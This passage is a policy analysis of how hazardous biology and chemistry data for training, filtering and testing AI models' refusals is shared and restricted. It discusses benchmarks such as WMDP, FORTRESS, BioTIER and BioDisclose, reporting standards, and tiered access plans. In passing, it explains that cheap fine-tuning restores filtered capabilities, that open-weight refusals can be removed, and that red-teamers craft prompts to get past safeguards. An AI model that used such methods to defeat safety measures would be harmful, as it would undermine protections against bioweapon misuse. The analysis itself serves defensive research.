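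Filtering weakened the model mainly on viral proteins, as intended. The unfiltered model's predictions of viral mutations improved by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the ranking from laboratory measurements. A model trained without viral proteins improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the effect, and predictions for some other families hardly changed.

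Fine-tuning also restored the lost performance cheaply, for between $47 and $79 of time on one type of AI chip even for the largest model. The 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly three to six times as much computing as the 650-million-parameter one, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That is plausible, but Beam is more than 150 times the size of their largest model, and they trained each model only once, using a single design.

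The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the right data, but this hardly matters for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), an earlier study of genetic models, also found that fine-tuning could recover some of what a filter had removed. The tests in the protein study measure prediction, and nobody yet knows how much a lower score reduces the chance of harm.

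The results were more encouraging for restricting data when the team filtered out only some viral families. The model got worse mainly on those families, so it could not make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. If the same holds for new data that is not yet public, controlling access to that data could protect more than filtering a model's training data does. For similar reasons, the team did not release the models, the filtered data or the fine-tuning code.

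Beam is not a test of any of this. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from its pretraining data, and says it also excluded operational material on cyberattacks. It describes no filter for biology or chemistry. Beam's first place on the pathogen test is consistent with the absence of such a filter, but does not prove that this was the cause.

### What a shared taxonomy could add

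Filtering training text requires a taxonomy of what counts as hazardous. The developer turns the taxonomy into a classifier, scores every document, removes those above a chosen threshold and trains on the rest. SecureBio intended BioTIER, the Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal Benchmark, for this use as well as for refusals. Open-weight developers may benefit from the taxonomy more than closed ones, because they cannot rely on a filter around the finished model.

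Leaving a heading out of the taxonomy would be a serious mistake. If text behaves like protein data, removing one subject will do little to weaken the model on a neighbouring subject that the taxonomy missed. Headings that are too broad would remove ordinary biology that doctors and students need. A closed developer can loosen a filter the next week, but a gap left by filtering the pretraining data is built into the model. One advantage of cheap fine-tuning is that a legitimate virologist could also restore the missing knowledge.

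A developer needs the taxonomy before it chooses its pretraining data. SecureBio's tests are useful shortly before release, but by then the developer has already paid for pretraining and will not start again over a poor score. Reflection is already training a larger open-weight model and says its future filters will screen for individual harms, so the next few months would be a good time to give it a taxonomy.

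### Leaks and training a model to comply

The main worry about sharing the data itself is that it could leak, or that a recipient could reverse the labels and train a model to answer every prompt. The second danger is limited because prompts without answers can make a model willing to respond but cannot teach it biology it does not know. An attacker with an open-weight model also does not need specialist prompts to remove its refusals. Anyone who argues that fine-tuning already makes refusals worthless must accept that leaked prompts would do little to help an attacker make a model comply.

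However, people can also learn from the prompts, and that danger remains. Material for pretraining filters needs even more care. The documents a filter removes are what an attacker would want for fine-tuning, already separated from the harmless ones, and a classifier trained to find such documents could help someone else collect them. A holder could share the taxonomy's headings fairly widely but restrict the removed text and the classifier to a few trusted developers.

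Releasing a model's weights could also leak the prompts it was trained on, because language models sometimes memorise training examples and outsiders can study a downloaded model for as long as they like without anyone noticing. A developer could reduce this risk by training on synthetic variations of the original prompts, or by letting the holder keep the prompts. SecureBio, which already tests some models before release, could tell the developer which themes its model failed on, and the developer could hire specialists to write new examples on those themes.

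## What academic researchers can obtain

Reflection had six of SecureBio's test sets and enough money to buy training data from contractors, but a university group that studies refusals usually has neither. It can download a few public datasets and apply for some restricted ones. Academics who work on AI and biological safety can apply for VCT, people with a record of AI safety work can apply for the full B3 outline, and verified biosecurity researchers can apply for BioTIER. All three are about biology, and there appears to be no equivalent for chemical weapons that an academic can request. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers only its members, so a university group gets nothing through it.

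### The public substitutes

| Public set | Biological and chemical content | What its makers left out | What a study can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, all multiple-choice | Sensitive and export-controlled information, including 122 biology questions | Whether a model refuses |
| ClearHarm | Part of a set of 179 prompts on five kinds of weapon | Dual-use questions | Over-refusal, and most mistakes near the boundary |
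| FORTRESS | 30 biological and 37 chemical prompts, with harmless counterparts | Classified information, long conversations and about half of the prompts | Weaknesses on particular topics |

Researchers can obtain the published questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers' private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse, and they spent more than $200,000 on expert-written questions to publish. To keep the set safe, they asked about subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as an earlier step in the same line of research. Specialists flagged anything sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

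The team also tested whether safe questions could stand in for dangerous ones. Two language models scored about as well on the 122 biology questions the team had removed as on the public ones. After the team trained the models to forget hazardous biology, their scores fell by similar amounts on both sets. This is good evidence that a safe test can track hazardous knowledge, although both models date from 2023 and multiple-choice questions only require a model to recognise the right answer.

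*Deep Ignorance* found that models could often answer multiple-choice biology questions correctly from the options alone. It dropped about a third of the questions for this reason and kept 868.

The main problem with using WMDP to study refusals is that models hardly ever refuse its questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones, and three other models refused none. GPT-oss 120B refused nearly half of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, so a researcher with only WMDP would badly underestimate how often it refuses hazardous requests.

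*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) contains only requests that a model should refuse in any context. Other public sets include many debatable prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack on a model's safeguards has obtained anything harmful. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest categories and write the prompts. They consider the 179 prompts enough for testing but not for training. The set is useful for comparing attacks, but it has no harmless prompts, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

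*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is the closest public substitute for the data that companies hold. Experienced red-teamers at the company Scale AI wrote its 500 public prompts to get past safeguards. Each prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer, and a harmless counterpart that can show whether a model also refuses safe requests.

However, most of the 500 prompts concern fraud, political violence and other crimes, and only 30 are biological. If a model handled 27 of those 30 safely, its true rate could be from about 74% to 97%. A researcher could not detect a modest improvement, let alone work out where in biology the model was weakest. Knight and colleagues also acknowledge that their red-teamers lack the specialist knowledge of real attackers.

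The harmless counterparts may be too easy as well. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean and English extension of the set, pairs one long request about industrial chemicals with a one-line question about cleaning a toilet. A model could answer that question and still refuse requests from most working chemists.

Researchers try to fill the gaps with their own prompts. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) combines FORTRESS's 180 prompts on CBRN weapons and explosives with 200 that its team generated automatically, 50 for each type of CBRN weapon. This improves coverage, but more of the biological prompts are machine-generated than written by Scale AI's red-teamers.

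Outside researchers can still get interesting results from very little data. For *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), the independent researcher DeLeeuw wrote 75 prompts over a hackathon weekend and ran them on five small open-weight models. One model, Google's Gemma 2, never clearly refused the prompts closest to real biological hazards. In a separate test, it refused between a quarter and a half of the questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal in the United States but not toxic. DeLeeuw suggests that refusals may depend more on whether a topic is illegal or taboo than on whether it is dangerous. The mushroom test seems to have had only a handful of questions, so the evidence for this is preliminary.

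DeLeeuw also tried to train a tool to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones using a model's internal activity. The attempt failed, and DeLeeuw attributes this to having only 22 example prompts.

### BioDisclose's access policy

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) has an unusually detailed written policy on who may have its data. The study graded how much five models revealed in response to 480 prompts, made up of 24 scenarios each worded in 20 ways. Claude Sonnet 5 gave detailed technical answers, or worse, to 9.2% of the prompts, and Qwen 3.7 Max to 64.0%. Only some of the scenarios involve pathogens, while others concern matters such as animal research and the misuse of human tissue samples.

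| Question | Answer in the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| What can anyone have? | The taxonomy, scenarios and templates with sensitive details replaced, grading rules, code, overall results and some edited answers |
| What is available only on request? | The full high-risk prompts, the sensitive details of each scenario and the most complete answers |
| What must a requester state? | The purpose of the research, the intended use, a plan for handling the data and an institutional affiliation |
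| What must an approved user promise? | Not to pass the material on, use it to make models more capable or reproduce sensitive content in public |
| How much does an approved user get? | Possibly only the minimum that the research needs |
| Who decides, how quickly, and with what right of appeal? | Not stated |

Outsiders can use the public part to check the team's statistics but not its judgements. A computer program graded the answers, and the team compared its grades with those of two people on a sample of 250. The human graders disagreed with about 15% of the program's marks of detailed or worse. To learn what kind of answer the program misgrades, an outsider would have to read some, and the most useful ones are probably restricted.

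Asking for an affiliation is an easy way to screen out strangers, but it would be a problem for an independent researcher like DeLeeuw. The policy is also unclear about refusal training. Zhu and colleagues list safety evaluation, auditing safeguards, comparing models and research on disclosure as intended uses. Training a model to refuse doesn't make it more capable in the ordinary sense, so the promise probably allows it, but a careful applicant would have to ask.

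The biggest omission is who decides whether to release the data, though presumably the three researchers do. Zhu and colleagues say that each release depends on whether the scientific value outweighs the added risk of misuse. This principle is reasonable, but two people could easily apply it differently. All three work at universities in China, and none lists a biosecurity institute as an affiliation. It is hard to see how they would check a stranger's data-handling plan. Even so, they have published more about their terms than SecureBio has for BioTIER or the B3 team has for its prompts.

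None of these holders appears to have published how many requests it has received, granted or refused. There also appear to be no public accounts from researchers whose requests failed. This may be because the holders approve nearly everyone, or because researchers who expect a refusal don't apply. Publishing an annual count of requests and decisions would help to settle this without revealing anything hazardous.

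The nearest evidence comes from medical genetics. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the committees that control access to people's genetic data for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The committees can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, obscure or aimed at research the committee dislikes, and appealing is difficult or impossible. A small non-profit or a team of three could easily have the same problems, since even an agency with dedicated staff has them.

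### Judging a private test from its description

Academics also lose the ability to check companies' claims about their own models. A developer's report on a new model often relies on private tests, which readers can judge only from the report's description.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how model reports describe ChemBio evaluations. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, an example question, how human experts scored and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025.

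Google's report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting partial successes, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another. None of the three reports included an example question or fully described how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model.

Anthropic's report, for instance, described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" about biological weapons and particular steps towards making one. Reed and colleagues note that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning, or whether a good answer was a general summary or a technical one. A model that scored 80%, say, might have memorised an encyclopedia or might be able to guide someone through making a weapon, and those possibilities call for very different safeguards.

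Outsiders can recheck a developer's results if they have the test questions, as SecureBio did for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on VCT, which looked like no progress. It had used an early version of the test in an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its harder, recommended format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio could do this because it holds VCT, whereas nobody could repeat Anthropic's test without its 33 questions.

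Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying. They admit that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores, but they let the companies' safety teams comment first. STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, and refusal tests need similar scrutiny.

No one appears to have repeated this comparison for 2026 reports, so it is hard to say whether they are better. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the number of WMDP questions, margins of error and refusal rates, but WMDP is public, so the company had nothing to protect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment, but outsiders cannot learn from this what was in a private test.

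The field has not agreed on how to compare results either. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes an effort, under way in August, to develop methods for comparing biological tests across organisations and countries. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether a developer's biological safeguards work or how they compare with another's.

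### Checking without holding the prompts

The easiest improvement would be to publish one example from each private test, with details such as the name of the pathogen removed. OpenAI did this in a 2024 study. The Frontier Model Forum recommended it to everyone in March 2025, but in the next few months three of its members published the reports that Reed and colleagues examined, none of which included an example. A company could pick a flattering question, but an outside body with access to the full set could choose one at random instead. Even then, one question out of 33 may not resemble the rest.

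When details are too sensitive to print, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the body instead of the company, which is usually an improvement, provided the body saw everything and was free to criticise.

Public score trackers let an academic compare models without having the questions. Scale AI's tracker, *Fortress*, uses both its public and its private prompts, 1,010 in all. Its scores are typically one to five points lower than those Knight and colleagues published for the same models using only the public prompts, so the public half gives a fair overall picture. But the tracker ranks models by a score that combines weapons with fraud and political violence, so a biosecurity researcher would do better to run the 30 biological prompts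 separately, using the free version in the open test library Inspect Evals. SecureBio's BioTIER tracker is specific to biology, but outsiders cannot check the labels.

When SecureBio tests a model itself, it publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes the findings out of context, and it publishes corrections. Academics therefore get an account that the developer did not write, though SecureBio chooses what to examine. In one report on OpenAI's models, SecureBio said it had not systematically tested whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards.

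SecureBio could also score models that academics have trained to refuse using a new method. It does not appear to have offered this to universities, but scoring a model would cost much less than writing a new test.

### Secure research environments

A more ambitious solution is a trusted research environment, where the data stays on protected computers. Approved researchers send in code to run on the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY in England works this way with health records.

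For refusal data, a student could submit an open-weight model and a program for testing it. The environment would run the model on BioTIER's hazardous prompts, grade the replies and return the refusal rate for each theme, without showing the student any prompts. A virologist who wanted to challenge the labels would need to read the prompts, perhaps on a supervised screen that blocks copying.

Closed models are harder to test this way because they run on the developer's computers, so the prompts would have to leave the environment and the developer could keep a copy. The developer would have to either install its model inside the environment, which it might refuse to do for a university, or promise not to store the prompts.

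Bloomfield and colleagues would not let researchers take models trained on the most hazardous data out of the environment, because the models could leak that data. Under this rule, a student could publish how well a new kind of refusal training worked but not release the trained model. Other researchers could repeat the experiment only inside the same environment.

Trusted research environments are also expensive, especially if they need enough computing power to train large models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform for pathogen data, with user fees to keep it running. No holder of refusal data appears to have set up anything similar.

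### Grading pathogen data by risk

The platform is part of a plan by Bloomfield and colleagues to sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with its own access rules. The plan covers data such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, which developers use to train specialised biological models.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
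| 0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Only for people who have proved their identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or escape immunity | Approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
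| 4 | How altered viruses could exceed natural ones in those respects | Screening beforehand, inside a secure environment |

The rules would apply only to new data, and regulators would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak. The plan assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability. The October protein study by Maiwald, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, gives this some support, since removing a family of viruses weakened models mainly on that family. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequences.

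An independent Pathogen Data Board, which Congress would have to create, would set the grades. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying cases itself, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to be neither hostile to scientists nor responsible for funding them, and the rules to cover private companies as well as government grantees.

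Most of this procedure would suit refusal data. It includes deadlines, appeals and a named decision-maker, all of which BioDisclose's policy lacks. Matching the controls to the danger of each part of a dataset would also be better than treating the whole dataset as secret. For example, expert-graded answers might be the only part that needed a secure environment.

Refusal data would need a different test for assigning grades. Bloomfield and colleagues ask what a biological model could learn from the data, whereas a grader of refusal data would have to consider what each prompt reveals to a human reader. If a prompt exposes a weakness, the grader could lower its grade once developers had fixed that weakness.

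Some of the security measures would also work less well for refusal data than for pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting how much data a user can download in a given time, which makes sense when training a model takes very many sequences, but someone can memorise a single revealing prompt. A holder of refusal data would also need to record separately whether a prompt is dangerous to read and whether publishing it would spoil a test, a problem that pathogen data does not have.

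DeLeeuw has already adopted tiered access for a set of 75 prompts. Anyone can download the two milder tiers, but users have to make a formal declaration to get the 22 prompts in the top tier. DeLeeuw describes this as consistent with the Biosecurity Data Levels, although a declaration is much weaker than the identity checks and secure environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for their upper levels.

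DeLeeuw also chose the tiers alone, as any holder of refusal data must while no board exists. A neutral board would be hard to find. SecureBio has the expertise but licenses its tests to AI companies, and the Frontier Model Forum depends on its members for support. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would be more independent of the industry, but it would need chemists to grade prompts about chemical weapons.
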